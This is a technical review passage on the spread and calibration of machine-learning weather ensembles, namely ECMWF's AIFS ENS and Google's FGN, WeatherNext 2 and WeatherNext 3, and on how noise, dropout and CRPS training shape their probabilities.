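One remedy is to shrink the perturbations. Halving their size cuts their variance to a quarter, 0.0625 in the example, and lowers the ratio to 1.03. Lang and colleagues report that reliability improved in first tests with a different perturbation size, but they show no data. Another remedy is to perturb the starting states in training too, so that the noise has to represent only the uncertainty that the perturbations leave out. Lang and colleagues see a risk in this because the perturbations ECMWF can supply are imperfect, and perturbed states may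 have different properties from the unperturbed analysis.

The ensemble may have too much spread because the initial perturbations are too large for a more accurate model, or because the noise already covers all of the starting-state error. Better reliability with smaller perturbations would fit both explanations, but the best perturbation size would be zero only under the second. Starting every member from the unperturbed analysis and comparing the spread with the error would show which explanation is right.

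### Evidence on the cause

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) came close to that experiment in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, a study of how errors spread between scales. They started 50 members of the operational version, AIFS ENS, from the ERA5 state for 26 June 2021, and they describe no perturbations to that state. At wavelengths of about 4,000 and 40,000 km, the AIFS ENS wind at 500 hPa began with less spread than in the IFS ensemble, caught up after about 12 hours, and then grew in spread at the same rate. Noise alone therefore produced as much large-scale spread as the IFS gets from perturbed starting states and random changes to its physics.

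That result supports the double-counting explanation, since adding perturbations would raise the spread above that of the IFS, even though AIFS ENS has a smaller error. The evidence is still weak, because it comes from one date within the years ECMWF used for fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues did not compare the spread with the forecast error.

Lang and colleagues also used the coarser version to forecast two to six weeks ahead, running eight members from each of 260 starting dates between 2018 and 2022. They perturbed the starting states with data-assimilation differences only, without singular vectors. They evaluated the forecasts of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a disturbance of wind and rain that moves eastwards around the tropics over several weeks. For an index of its wind pattern, spread closely matched the error of the ensemble mean at all lead times. This would be expected if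 singular vectors were the main cause of the excess spread, but the index describes a planet-sized tropical pattern, and the excess spread in the 2024 test lay outside the tropics.

The extra spread seems to be a problem of size more than of pattern. Bonte and Vannitsem studied 100 AIFS ENS forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential from July to November 2025. They split each ensemble's variance into 49 independent map patterns, the most that 50 members can define, and checked whether the error of the ensemble mean was divided among them in the same proportions. After the first few days it largely was, and the match was about as close as in the IFS ensemble. They compared only proportions, so their results do not show whether the total variance is right.

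At long lead times, the 49 patterns could describe about 70% of the length of the error, or half of its square. The other half of the squared error lay in patterns that no combination of the 50 members contains. Ensembles with the same variance at each scale but random patterns described 45% of the length. At the start of the forecast the two figures were almost equal, at 38% for the original ensemble and 35% for the random patterns.

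### The operational model

ECMWF began running the finer version operationally on 1 July 2025 as AIFS ENS. In a test from March 2024 to March 2025, Lang and Magnusson found improvements of up to 25% over the IFS ensemble. They also found that AIFS ENS was still over-dispersed for a range of variables above the surface, and again gave the borrowed starting perturbations as the likely reason. They wrote that AIFS ENS "might require a different initial perturbation amplitude", but gave no results with a different amplitude.

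ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists too much spread in 850 hPa temperature (about 1.5 km up) between days 2 and 8, and notes that "re-scaling is under investigation". Double counting could plausibly cause an excess that fades later, because at long range the members differ almost as much as randomly chosen days of the season, so slightly more disagreement at the start adds little to the spread.

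Some of the spread in AIFS ENS is unrelated to the weather. Over high mountains, the pressure levels nearest sea level lie underground, and the network can produce wild values there. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a guide for forecasters, includes a six-day forecast with a spread of 8 to 14 °C in parts of the southern Andes. A forecaster could mistake this for great uncertainty about the temperature.

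Version 2 replaced the first on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF, it replaces the almost fair CRPS with a loss that scores several spatial scales, and it adds ocean waves, snow cover and a level at 10 hPa. ECMWF timed it to coincide with an upgrade of the IFS, because AIFS ENS starts from the IFS analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first AIFS version made errors in 2-metre temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis. Fine-tuning on trial data from the upgraded IFS removed almost all of this increase. If the noise accounts for the errors of the analysis used in training, a change of analysis can also leave the network with the wrong amount of spread.

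It is unclear whether version 2 still counts starting-state error twice. ECMWF's notes on the upgrade mention only the unperturbed IFS control state as the starting point. If all members start from that state, the perturbations are gone and the error is no longer counted twice. But the notes also list 50 "perturbed members", which could mean members with perturbed starting states or members that differ only through noise. The known issues include over-dispersion, but ECMWF keeps outdated entries there for users of archived forecasts, so this one may not apply to version 2.

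### A control that is also a random draw

Lang and colleagues explain that the control member of the first version draws noise like the others because the network learned to forecast only with noise. AIFS-CRPS therefore has no noise-free run to serve as a traditional control. ECMWF's material on version 2 still lists a control and mentions no change to how it works.

According to ECMWF's guide, the control scores better than the other members, possibly by the equivalent of 6 to 12 hours of lead time, because of its unperturbed start. Double counting would produce such a gap. In the example above, the control's expected squared error is 2, with 1 from the outcome's variation and 1 from the control's own noise. The expected squared error is 2.25 for a perturbed member and 1 for the mean of a large ensemble. The control's typical error is therefore 6% smaller than a perturbed member's and 41%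 larger than the ensemble mean's.

The control is random, so different noise would give a different forecast, but the usual charts make this easy to forget. In the guide's sample forecast for Riga, the control is a continuous red line drawn over box plots of the ensemble's range, next to a blue line for AIFS Single, the deterministic model.

Pairing members by number is also misleading. In the forecasts that Bonte and Vannitsem studied, member 12 of AIFS ENS and member 12 of the IFS ensemble started from the same perturbed state. For such pairs, they measured the angle between the two members' departures from their own ensemble means, where 0° means the same pattern and 90° means unrelated patterns. The angle rose quickly to about 50°, stayed there until about two days into the forecast, and then climbed towards 90°.

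ECMWF's tropical cyclone products for version 2 contain 52 tracks, of which 50 come from the perturbed members, one from the control and one from AIFS Single. AIFS Single was trained on squared error, so its track isn't a draw from the same distribution as the other 51. As one track in 52, it can shift a probability by no more than about two percentage points.

### Too little spread at weather stations

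The same system has too little spread when compared with wind measurements near the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared AIFS ENS and the IFS ensemble with 10-metre wind speeds at 9,246 stations from 13 September to 30 November 2025. The rank histograms of both were strongly U-shaped, and those of AIFS ENS were further from flat at every lead time shown. The CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse. Both ensembles scored worse than a simple forecast made from each station's latest 50 observations.

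Part of the explanation is that a station measures the wind at one point, while an AIFS ENS value represents an area about 30 km across. Hills, trees and buildings make the station's wind differ from the area's in ways that no member represents. If these local effects added a variance of 1 to the outcome in the earlier example, the ratio of spread to error would fall from 1.12 to 0.79 without any change in the forecasts. The IFS's 9 km grid captures more local variation, and Kocsis and Baran suggest that resolution partly explains its lead. The smaller surface spread that Lang and colleagues found in their finer-resolution version would add to the gap.

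Results for wind near the ground are mixed. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS had a better CRPS than the IFS at stations in the tropics and the northern extratropics from February to September 2024. Lang and Magnusson later found the IFS better, in agreement with Kocsis and Baran. The tests covered different periods and sets of stations.

Statistical post-processing uses recent forecasts and observations to correct new forecasts, and Kocsis and Baran tried two methods. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the members with a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. Before the cut, the curve has

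centre = a + b² × ensemble mean, and variance = c² + d² × ensemble variance.

For each station and lead time, they chose the four numbers a, b, c and d that gave the lowest CRPS over the previous 60 days. a and b correct the bias, d rescales the ensemble's spread, and c adds a constant uncertainty that the members lack. The other method, quantile regression, doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution. It predicts 50 points of the distribution from the ensemble's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with similar stations sorted into 100 groups.

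Post-processing removed most of the difference between the two systems. In the table, a negative number means that AIFS ENS had the worse CRPS.

| Forecast | AIFS ENS against IFS, day 1 | AIFS ENS against IFS, day 10 | Stations with a significant difference, day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | −4.6% | −3.7% | 64% |
| After EMOS | −2.7% | +0.1% | 25% |
| After quantile regression | −2.8% | 0.0% | 26% |

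Up to day 11, the corrected forecasts from both systems were significantly better than the forecast made from recent observations. With EMOS, the IFS kept a significant lead over AIFS ENS only for the first four days and on day 15. Much of the gap between the raw forecasts thus came from errors that EMOS can correct with a few parameters per station, and a user who post-processes the forecasts loses little by choosing AIFS ENS.

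Kocsis and Baran found that EMOS gave the lower CRPS during the first week, but quantile regression was better calibrated, with flatter rank histograms at every lead time they examined.

These corrections are specific to the versions that produced the training forecasts. ECMWF replaced both systems on 12 May 2026, so a 60-day training window contained forecasts from the old versions until about mid-July.

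## FGN: 32 random numbers for a whole weather map

Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN) turns 32 random numbers into a forecast for the whole globe. Each ensemble member uses a new set of numbers for every six-hour step, and the network applies that set everywhere, whereas AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise at every grid point. FGN is the basis of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble, whose launch 9to5Google (2025) reported in November 2025. In a test on 2023 weather, FGN's spread closely matched its error. Its maps were also largely coherent, although the loss scores each location separately. The usual explanation is that so few random numbers leave little room for incoherent maps, which is plausible but untested.

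### Two towns that always share a temperature

FGN's loss depends only on the marginal distribution of each variable at each place, so a network can minimize it and still get the joint distribution wrong.

Suppose two towns always have the same temperature, which varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1. One ensemble draws a single temperature per member and uses it for both towns. Another draws a separate temperature for each town. At each town, the members of both ensembles follow exactly the right distribution, so both ensembles have an expected fair CRPS of 0.564, and more training data would not favor either one.

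The difference matters to anyone who needs a forecast for both towns together, such as a company that heats them. If the two towns' values are drawn independently, their average has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and so a spread of 0.71, whereas the real average has a spread of 1.

| | One draw for both towns | A separate draw for each town |
|---|---|---|
| Expected CRPS at each town | 0.564 | 0.564 |
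| Spread of the two-town average | 1 | 0.71 |
| Expected CRPS of the average | 0.564 | 0.578 |
| Spread of the difference between the towns | 0 | 1.41 |
| Expected CRPS of the difference | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chance that both are more than 2 above normal | 2.3% | 0.05% |

The CRPS of the average is only 2.5% worse for the incoherent ensemble, because the CRPS is flat near its minimum. The fault is much easier to see in differences between places and in averages over many places. With 100 such towns, the average of separate draws would have a spread of only 0.1, and its CRPS would be 32% worse.

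### One noise vector for the globe

FGN has an encoder, a processor and a decoder, like AIFS-CRPS. Its internal grid is a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the sphere. The processor has 24 transformer layers, and each network has about 180 million weights.

As in AIFS-CRPS, the noise sets the scales and shifts in the conditional normalisation layers. In FGN, the noise is a single list of 32 standard normal numbers, which the network first multiplies by a learned matrix. Every point on the map and every conditional normalisation layer receives the same list.

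The scales and shifts are weights of the network, so changing them amounts to running a slightly different network. Alet and colleagues write the weights of one member at one step as

θ = θ* + Δ × ε,

where θ* is the central set of weights, ε is the noise, and the learned matrix Δ determines how the noise changes the weights. They compare this to the schemes that physics-based ensembles use to vary the parameters of their models.

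Changing one weight everywhere can have different effects in different places. Suppose a toy network forecasts each town's temperature change as w times how much warmer the incoming air is than the town. If the noise raises w from 1 to 1.1, a town with incoming air 5 degrees warmer is forecast to warm by 5.5 degrees instead of 5, while the forecast for a town in uniform air doesn't change. Neighbouring towns with similar incoming air change by similar amounts. The members differ most where the weather is changing, and within each member, two towns with identical inputs always get identical forecasts.

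Setting the noise to zero runs the network with its central weights. That run may not be the central forecast, because FGN's loss never scores it and averaging a network's weights generally doesn't average its outputs. *Kastor* (Couairon, Jacq and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that pushes the zero-noise run towards the centre of the distribution. The tests used simulations of fluids and other physical systems, not weather forecasts.

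Alet and colleagues trained each network in four stages:

- 400,000 weight updates on a 1° grid with 12-hour steps
- 100,000 updates on the same grid with six-hour steps
- 32,000 updates on a 0.25° grid
- 18,000 updates on ECMWF's operational analyses, with rollouts of up to eight steps, or two days

The first three training stages used ERA5. Larger versions of the network began to overfit the training data, so the weight of geopotential in the loss was halved to limit this. Generating one 15-day ensemble member takes just under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips.

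### Four networks and the choice of score

The noise vector represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when a model has only an incomplete description of the atmosphere. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which comes from limited data and imperfect training. To represent it, Alet and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights. In their tests, each network produced 14 of the 56 members, and a single network produced all 15 days of each member. Google says the operational WeatherNext 2 has 64 members.

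Using several networks improves both accuracy and spread. Suppose the outcome varies around the best possible forecast with a variance of 1. Each network reproduces that variance, but its centre has its own error, with a variance of 0.1. One network has a squared spread of 1 and a squared error of 1.1, so its spread-skill ratio is 0.95. Pooling four networks raises the squared spread to 1.075, because their centres differ, and lowers the squared error to 1.025, because their errors partly cancel. The ratio is then 1.02.

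The fair CRPS assumes independent members, which an equal split between networks violates, so the main comparison uses the ordinary CRPS. If every member came from a randomly chosen network, two members would share a network 25% of the time. With exactly 14 members from each network, a member shares its network with only 13 of the other 55, or 23.6%. Members from different networks tend to differ more, so the fair CRPS slightly overstates the distance between members and comes out too low.

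The effect is tiny, lowering the score by less than 0.1% in the example above. The ordinary score's penalty on small ensembles is larger, but it affects both models almost equally because their ensembles are the same size. The comparison of FGN with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble used the fair score, and the ordinary score gave almost the same results.

### The 2023 test

Alet and colleagues mainly compared FGN with GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier ensemble model. GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map over many passes through the network. It is trained to model the joint distribution directly. The comparison used the version of GenCast that Google ran operationally, and both models started four times a day from ECMWF's analyses.

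FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the targets (a target is one combination of variable, height and lead time). The average improvement was 6.5% and the largest 18%. The error of the ensemble mean was also lower on every target, by 5.8% on average.

These two averages suggest that FGN scored better mainly because its error was smaller. If the ratio of spread to error stays the same, the CRPS falls in proportion to the error, so a 5.8% smaller error explains most of a 6.5% better score. FGN was also well calibrated, with spread-skill ratios close to 1 at all lead times for the variables shown. GenCast's ratios were slightly further from 1 during the first five to seven days. Such pooled ratios could be close to 1 even if the spread were too large on calm days and too small on unsettled ones.

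Google's launch announcement, *WeatherNext 2*, also gives the 99.9% figure. It is the share of comparisons in which the new model beat its predecessor, sometimes by a small margin, not how often its forecasts are right. The product also differs slightly from the tested model. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the product's training included records of tropical cyclones and wind at a height of 100 metres.

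FGN's members all start from the same unperturbed analysis, so the learned noise must also account for errors in the starting state. FGN's ratios near 1 show that learned noise can do this without perturbed starting states. This supports the double-counting explanation for the excess spread in AIFS ENS, although the two networks differ in too many ways for a clean test. Rasp and colleagues describe the 50 perturbed members of AIFS ENS version 2 as starting from perturbed states, so errors in the starting state could still be counted twice.

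Alet and colleagues also measured how useful the forecasts are for decisions about extreme weather. Suppose a user can pay to prepare for an event or risk a larger loss by not preparing. For that choice, the relative economic value of forecasts is 0 if they are no more useful than long-term frequencies and 1 if they are perfect. FGN and GenCast had similar value one, five and seven days ahead for temperatures above the 99.99th percentile, but FGN had more value for winds above that percentile.

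FGN had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.3% of targets, with an average improvement of 10.8%. The average improvement was 12.0% before ECMWF moved its ensemble to a finer grid in June 2023 and 9.7% afterwards.

### Scores for areas and combinations of variables

Scores at single points cannot detect the fault in the two-town example, so Alet and colleagues also scored quantities that depend on several values at once.

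The first test, pooled CRPS, averages a variable over an area in each member and in the analysis, then computes the CRPS of the averages. It was run on areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, and again with the highest value in each area instead of the average. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on area averages and by 7.5% on area maxima. Its advantage shrank at longer lead times.

These results rule out severe incoherence. If neighbouring points varied independently, averages over large areas would have almost no spread, and the pooled scores would be much worse. Milder incoherence could still go unnoticed. In the example of the two towns, the incoherent ensemble scores only 2.5% worse on the two-town average, so a model with 6.5% better accuracy would still score better overall. Spread-skill ratios for the pooled values would be a more sensitive test, but Alet and colleagues report only scores for them.

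The second test uses combinations of variables. FGN forecasts the west-east and south-north components of the wind, which together determine its speed. Suppose a front may or may not have passed a town, so the wind there is equally likely to be 10 m/s from the south or 10 m/s from the west. If an ensemble drew the two components independently, a quarter of its members would have no wind and another quarter would have 14 m/s, even though each component had the right probabilities. FGN's CRPS for wind speed was 4.8% better than GenCast's on average, with an improvement of 10.4% at short lead times but only 1 to 2% at long ones.

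FGN's average lead was 7.8% for the difference in geopotential between 300 and 500 hPa. This test is demanding because the two levels vary together, and errors in their relationship affect a difference much more than an average. If two places or levels have a correlation of 0.9 and an ensemble treats them as independent, its CRPS is about 2% worse than the best possible for their average and 53% worse for their difference.

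Alet and colleagues also compared power spectra, which measure how much a map varies at each wavelength. FGN kept its fine detail out to 15 days, where a blurred model would lose it. Its forecasts of smooth fields such as 500 hPa geopotential had some extra variation at wavelengths of around 100 km, but this was far smaller than the main signal. A spectrum doesn't show where the features lie, so a matching spectrum is only weak evidence of realistic maps.

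### A smaller version without rollout training

FGN is much larger than GenCast, which has about 57 million weights, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of size. Rollout training is another complication, because it indirectly favours coherent maps. The network's first map becomes its next input, and an impossible combination of neighbouring values in that map can spoil the second forecast at every place nearby. The loss after two steps therefore depends on the pattern of the first map, even though it still scores each place separately.

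To separate these effects, Alet and colleagues trained smaller versions with GenCast's number of layers, layer width and 12-hour time step.

| Version of FGN | Targets on which its CRPS matched or beat GenCast's | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One small network, no rollout training | 91% | 2.7% |
| One small network, rollouts of up to eight steps | 99.8% | 4% |
| Four large networks, rollouts, six-hour steps | 99.9% | 6.5% |

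The first version is the most informative because its loss could not reward coherence, yet it still generally beat GenCast on pooled scores, wind speed and the geopotential difference. Something in the network itself must therefore favour coherent maps. The third version differs from the second in three ways, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the four networks alone.

In the version without rollout training, about one forecast in a thousand had also turned into an unphysical map full of artefacts by day 15. If these failures occur independently across members, roughly one 56-member ensemble in twenty would contain one. A single bad member barely changes the ensemble's probabilities, but a user who picked it would get a useless forecast. Alet and colleagues found no such cases in the versions with rollout training.

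### Do few random numbers force coherence?

For a given starting state, 32 random numbers determine all 87 million values in the output. Alet and colleagues speculate that the network therefore cannot adjust each place separately, and that the easiest way to get all the marginal distributions right may be to learn how places vary together. *STIPP* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting at weather stations in the French Alps, also treats the importance of a short noise vector as only a hypothesis.

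A direct test would be to train the same network with vectors of different lengths. The published versions of FGN differ in size, rollout training and number of networks, but all appear to use 32 numbers. Evidence from other models is indirect. In *CRPS-LAM*, Larsson, Oskarsson and colleagues (2025) used a 32-number vector in a regional model with a 10 km grid and obtained realistic maps. They credit both the shared noise and their network's use of the same weights at every location. Their ensemble had too little spread, as did the two models they compared it with.

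Other networks produce coherent forecasts with many more random numbers:

- AIFS-CRPS draws noise at every grid point, and its attention layers turn it into weather patterns.
- Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, trained a version of NVIDIA's ATLAS model with a shared vector of 3,328 numbers. They added a second CRPS term that scores the strength of each spatial wave pattern, and they report that it made short vectors unnecessary.
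- Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, used dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the values inside the network. In their tests, this gave a better CRPS than noise in the normalisation layers.

These results are not conclusive, but together they suggest that a short vector is one way to get coherent maps and not the only one. ATLAS shows that a long vector can work if the loss also rewards realistic patterns, though this version still had too little spread for its error. The U-Cast comparison uses CRPS at single points, which cannot measure coherence. Weights that are the same everywhere, and layers that pass information between places, probably also help make the maps coherent.

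A short vector can also make unrelated places vary together. For small noise, the members' departures from their centre are roughly sums of 32 patterns, each multiplied by one random number. In the toy network, the draw that strengthens warming over France also strengthens it over Japan, although the two are unrelated. With only 32 patterns, 100 places that should be unrelated must have correlations with a typical size (root mean square) of at least about 0.15. This minimum is only approximate because the real network is not linear. New draws at every step also add patterns, up to 1,280 after ten days, which would lower the minimum to almost zero for 100 places.

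Pooled scores would not reveal such false links between continents, because the largest pooling areas are 3,828 km across. Insurers and other users with interests in several parts of the world would be most exposed. Rasp and colleagues found a related fault in the successor model, whose station forecasts can have single members that are too warm or too cold across the whole globe.

Some FGN maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the model's internal mesh, mostly in humidity high in the atmosphere, which has a small weight in the loss. Alet and colleagues suspect that the short vector also causes these patterns. They suggest that 32 numbers may constrain the output slightly too much and create false correlations between neighbouring points, and that a somewhat longer vector might remove the patterns. Rasp and colleagues see similar patterns in WeatherNext 3 but attribute them to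 the loss, which does not penalise wrong relationships between places. If they are right, the remedy would be a different loss rather than a longer vector.

Training can also fail by chance. One of the networks that Alet and colleagues trained for FGN produced several unstable forecasts, which they noticed in the average spectra for 2022, their validation year. They replaced it with a network trained from a different random start before the 2023 test. If they had kept it, the faulty network would have produced a quarter of the members in every ensemble.

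## WeatherNext 3: too little spread on new data, and flaws in single members

WeatherNext 3, which Google introduced in September 2026, keeps FGN's basic design, with a short noise vector shared by the whole globe and a CRPS loss that scores each value separately. It has a larger network and learns from more kinds of data. At medium range, its CRPS is about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's for most variables above the surface. But a network fits its spread to its errors on the training data, and its errors on new weather are larger, so its spread is too small there. Rasp and colleagues compensate with a second source of randomness that the loss doesn't count as spread. They also describe flaws in individual members that mostly disappear in the ensemble's median and other quantiles.

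WeatherNext 3 produces 64 members and starts a new forecast every hour, using satellite images as well as analyses. It forecasts surface variables hour by hour on a 0.1° grid (about 11 km). Separate outputs cover rain, tropical cyclones, and temperature and humidity at weather stations.

### Why a close fit leaves too little spread

The expected CRPS is lowest when the ensemble's spread matches its error, but the training loss measures only the error on the training data. Suppose the ensemble mean has a typical error of 1 on the training years and 1.1 on later weather. Training pushes the spread towards 1, so the spread-skill ratio on new weather is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the distributions are normal, the ensemble's central 90% range then contains the outcome 87% of the time. The ensemble gives a 1.4% chance to an outcome more than 2.2 (two typical errors on new weather) above its mean,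 when the true chance is 2.3%. The CRPS is only 0.2% worse than with the right spread.

The gap arises because the training data contain one outcome for each starting state. A network with enough weights can partly memorise those outcomes, including their unpredictable part. If it memorised all of them, its members could agree exactly on the training data and have zero loss there.

Ordinary linear regression shows how this works in a simple case. Suppose outcomes scatter around the true line with variance σ². A fit with p adjustable numbers to n cases leaves an average squared error of

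σ²(1 − p/n) on the cases used for the fit, and σ²(1 + p/n) on fresh outcomes at the same inputs.

Errors of 1 on the old cases and 1.1 on the new ones correspond to p/n = 0.095, or about one adjustable number for every ten cases. The true scatter σ² is then 1.105, between the squared errors of 1 and 1.21. A spread fitted to the old cases is too small because it underestimates the scatter of the outcomes and leaves out the error in the fitted line. Pooling several networks helps mainly with the error in the fit, and only partly, because networks trained on the same years share some of their mistakes.

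*Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) derives a similar result for downscaling, which turns coarse weather maps into finer ones. In the models it covers, one network predicts the average and a second learns the distribution of the remaining errors, or residuals. These are smaller on the training data than on new data, which the paper calls "residual optimism". In the simplest case, where the second network's average correction on new data is zero, the spread-skill ratio is the square root of the average squared residual on the training data divided by that on new data. If these averages are 1 and 1.21, the ratio is again 0.91. The fault can therefore affect any model that learns its spread from data it has already fitted, whether or not it is trained with the CRPS.

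*Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that fits this account. It compares two versions of a transformer trained on a 1.5° grid with the same computing budget. One first learned to make deterministic forecasts and then switched to the CRPS, while the other used the CRPS from the start. After training on single six-hour steps, the first version had a loss of 0.27 and the second 0.29. After rollout training, both had almost the same CRPS in the test year 2020, about 6% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But the second version, which had fitted its training data less closely, had a spread-skill ratio closer to 1. This evidence is only suggestive, because the losses come from an earlier stage of training than the ratios.

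### Epistemic dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of values, called a mask, and each mask leaves a slightly different, thinner network. Developers mostly use dropout in training to prevent overfitting. Diaconu and colleagues found that removing it from their deterministic model increased the error one day ahead by 17.6%.

If dropout stays on during forecasting, it also makes members differ. Epistemic dropout, the method in WeatherNext 3, handles the masks differently in training and in use:

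1. In each training step, the network draws one mask, and both training members use it.
2. The two members get different noise vectors, so the noise is the only source of difference between them.
3. The CRPS compares the two members with the outcome and adjusts the effect of the noise until the spread fits the training error.
4. In a real forecast, every member draws its own mask at every step, as well as its own noise.

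The different masks then add spread to what the noise produces. In the example, the noise gives the members a variance of 1, and the squared error on new weather is 1.21. If the masks added an independent variance of 0.21 and left the error unchanged, the ratio would return to 1.

Sharing one mask across the training members prevents the loss from counting the mask's effect as part of the spread. With separate masks, the network would learn to make the combined spread from the masks and the noise match the training error, and the ensemble would still have too little spread on new weather.

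| | Ordinary dropout as the noise | Epistemic dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Masks in training | One for each member | One shared by all members |
| Spread that the loss adjusts | Spread from the masks | Spread from the noise vector |
| Masks in use | One for each member and step | One for each member and step |
| Spread on new weather | About the same as in training | Larger than in training |

The drawback of dropout is that the loss does not set the extra spread to the right size. The size of that spread depends on the share of values that dropout switches off and on how sensitive the network is to losing them, so developers have to check it on data they kept out of training. The same dropout setting also applies to every variable, although the gap between training and test error can differ between variables.

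Rasp and colleagues say that epistemic dropout was important for preserving spread, because WeatherNext 3 has more capacity and fewer networks than its predecessor. They widened the internal layers from 768 to 1,024 numbers, increased the transformer layers from 24 to 32, and pooled two separately trained networks instead of four. In the earlier example of pooled networks, where each network's centre had its own error, going from four networks to two lowers the ratio from 1.02 to 1.00. They give no figures for the spread without epistemic dropout, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

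### When dropout is the only noise

U-Cast, Otter and Sonny-ENS use ordinary dropout as their main or only source of randomness. All three train with the fair CRPS on two members with different dropout masks, so the loss adjusts the spread that the masks create. Their calibration varies widely.

| System | Weights per network | Networks pooled | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Cast | 895 million | 4 | Above 0.85 for nearly all variables and lead times |
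| Otter | 1.5 billion | 3 | 0.94 on average |
| Sonny-ENS | 69 million | 3 | 0.99 on average |

The best-calibrated system has by far the smallest network, as we would expect if overfitting causes the lack of spread. But the systems differ in other ways too. For example, U-Cast had no rollout training, so its loss never scored the spread beyond the first 12 hours.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest a different cause for U-Cast's lack of spread. Members made with different dropout masks still share most of their weights, so they may be too similar. That explanation is incomplete, because members made from noise vectors also share their weights. In the team's tests, the noise vector generally gave better spread than dropout, despite its worse CRPS.

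They also tried dropout rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, meaning the share of values switched off. The CRPS changed by no more than about 1%, and the lowest rate gave the best-calibrated spread. They call this counter-intuitive, since more dropout might be expected to add variety. But the network can adjust its weights to strengthen or weaken the effect of the masks, so the dropout rate doesn't set the spread directly.

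Diaconu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Otter, where dropout gave a better CRPS than noise in the normalisation layers but slightly less spread. They also compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Muon, a recent optimiser, gave a better CRPS than the more common AdamW but more under-dispersed ensembles. In the version with noise layers, changing the learning rate moved the ratio from 0.932 to 0.957 with almost no effect on the CRPS. Training choices that seem unrelated to uncertainty can therefore change an ensemble's calibration, and choosing among them by CRPS alone can favour too little spread.

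*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) shows that ordinary dropout can also produce nearly the right amount of spread. The ensemble has 51 members, 17 from each of three networks, all started from the same ERA5 state. Cheon trained the networks on data from 1979 to 2018, made every design decision using 2019, and tested on 2020 and 2022. The spread-skill ratio averaged 0.99 over days 1 to 10 in both test years. However, FGN, a larger model, was more accurate in the 2022 test, with a 6.3% lower CRPS.

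Cheon also measured how much the dropout masks change the network's internal features in the first step. The changes were 3.8 times larger within 20° of the equator than at latitudes above 45°. But the spread in 500 hPa geopotential then grew most in the middle latitudes, by a factor of 4.2 over the next three days near 50°N, against 1.5 at the equator. The map of growth had a correlation of 0.91 with the Eady growth rate, a measure of how quickly storms can develop from temperature contrasts. Dropout starts the differences, and the network's learned weather dynamics amplify them where real errors would grow. The maps are averages over many dates, so they don't establish that the spread is right on a particular day.

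Even a well-calibrated ensemble can have too little spread when its input data change. Starting Sonny-ENS from ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5 worsened its day-1 CRPS by 9 to 14%. Cheon doesn't report the spread for those forecasts. If the error rose by 10% and the spread stayed the same, a spread-to-error ratio of 0.99 would fall to 0.90.

### Better rain probabilities, too little spread for cyclones

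WeatherNext 3's calibration improved most clearly for rain. Rasp and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for 1 mm of rain in six hours, using IMERG, a satellite-based NASA rain estimate, as the truth. WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave overconfident probabilities. WeatherNext 3's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies through all 15 days.

Much of this gain may come from the training data and not from a better spread. WeatherNext 2 learned rain only from analyses, which have known rain biases. WeatherNext 3 also learned from IMERG and PARDIG, Google's own estimate, which a separate network makes from satellite radar and other data. The diagrams show the PARDIG output, but IMERG isn't fully independent evidence, because WeatherNext 3 trained on both products. At short lead times, the CRPS gains reach 60% against IMERG, but only 30% against a radar-based product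 for the United States and 10% against rain gauges. The diagrams cover a single, fairly light threshold, and the tests of rain probabilities stop at 4 mm in six hours, so calibration for dangerous rain remains unknown.

For tropical cyclones, WeatherNext 3 has a smaller average error than WeatherNext 2, but its spread is often less adequate. In a comparison of 2024 storms worldwide, it was more under-dispersed for intensity (the strongest sustained wind) and for the distance that winds of 34 and 50 knots extend from the centre. For the extent of 64-knot winds, roughly hurricane strength, its spread was slightly worse at short lead times and slightly better at long ones. A user could therefore get a more accurate central forecast of a storm's strength and still underestimate the chance of a much stronger storm.

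Rasp and colleagues think the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data. That is plausible, because cyclone data are scarce compared with temperature or wind data, and the loss gives cyclone intensity a weight of 20, against 1 for most upper-air variables. If they are right, the extra spread from epistemic dropout did not fully offset the overfitting.

Station forecasts allow a more direct check of overfitting. The team kept 5% of the land stations out of training, and errors there were only a few percent larger than at the training stations. The gap in error between past and future weather could still be larger, because this check covers only new places.

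### What goes wrong inside a member

Rasp and colleagues report that most forecast maps look realistic, but they found three kinds of flaw in individual members.

- **Hexagonal patterns.** These resemble the honeycombs in FGN's maps. They are most severe in the rain and station forecasts, and they are stronger in the PARDIG rain forecasts than in the IMERG ones.
- **Global shifts.** In the station forecasts, one member tends to be warmer or colder than the ensemble mean across the whole world.
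- **Jumps every six hours.** The station forecasts, and to some extent the rain forecasts, change abruptly where one six-hour step ends and the next begins.

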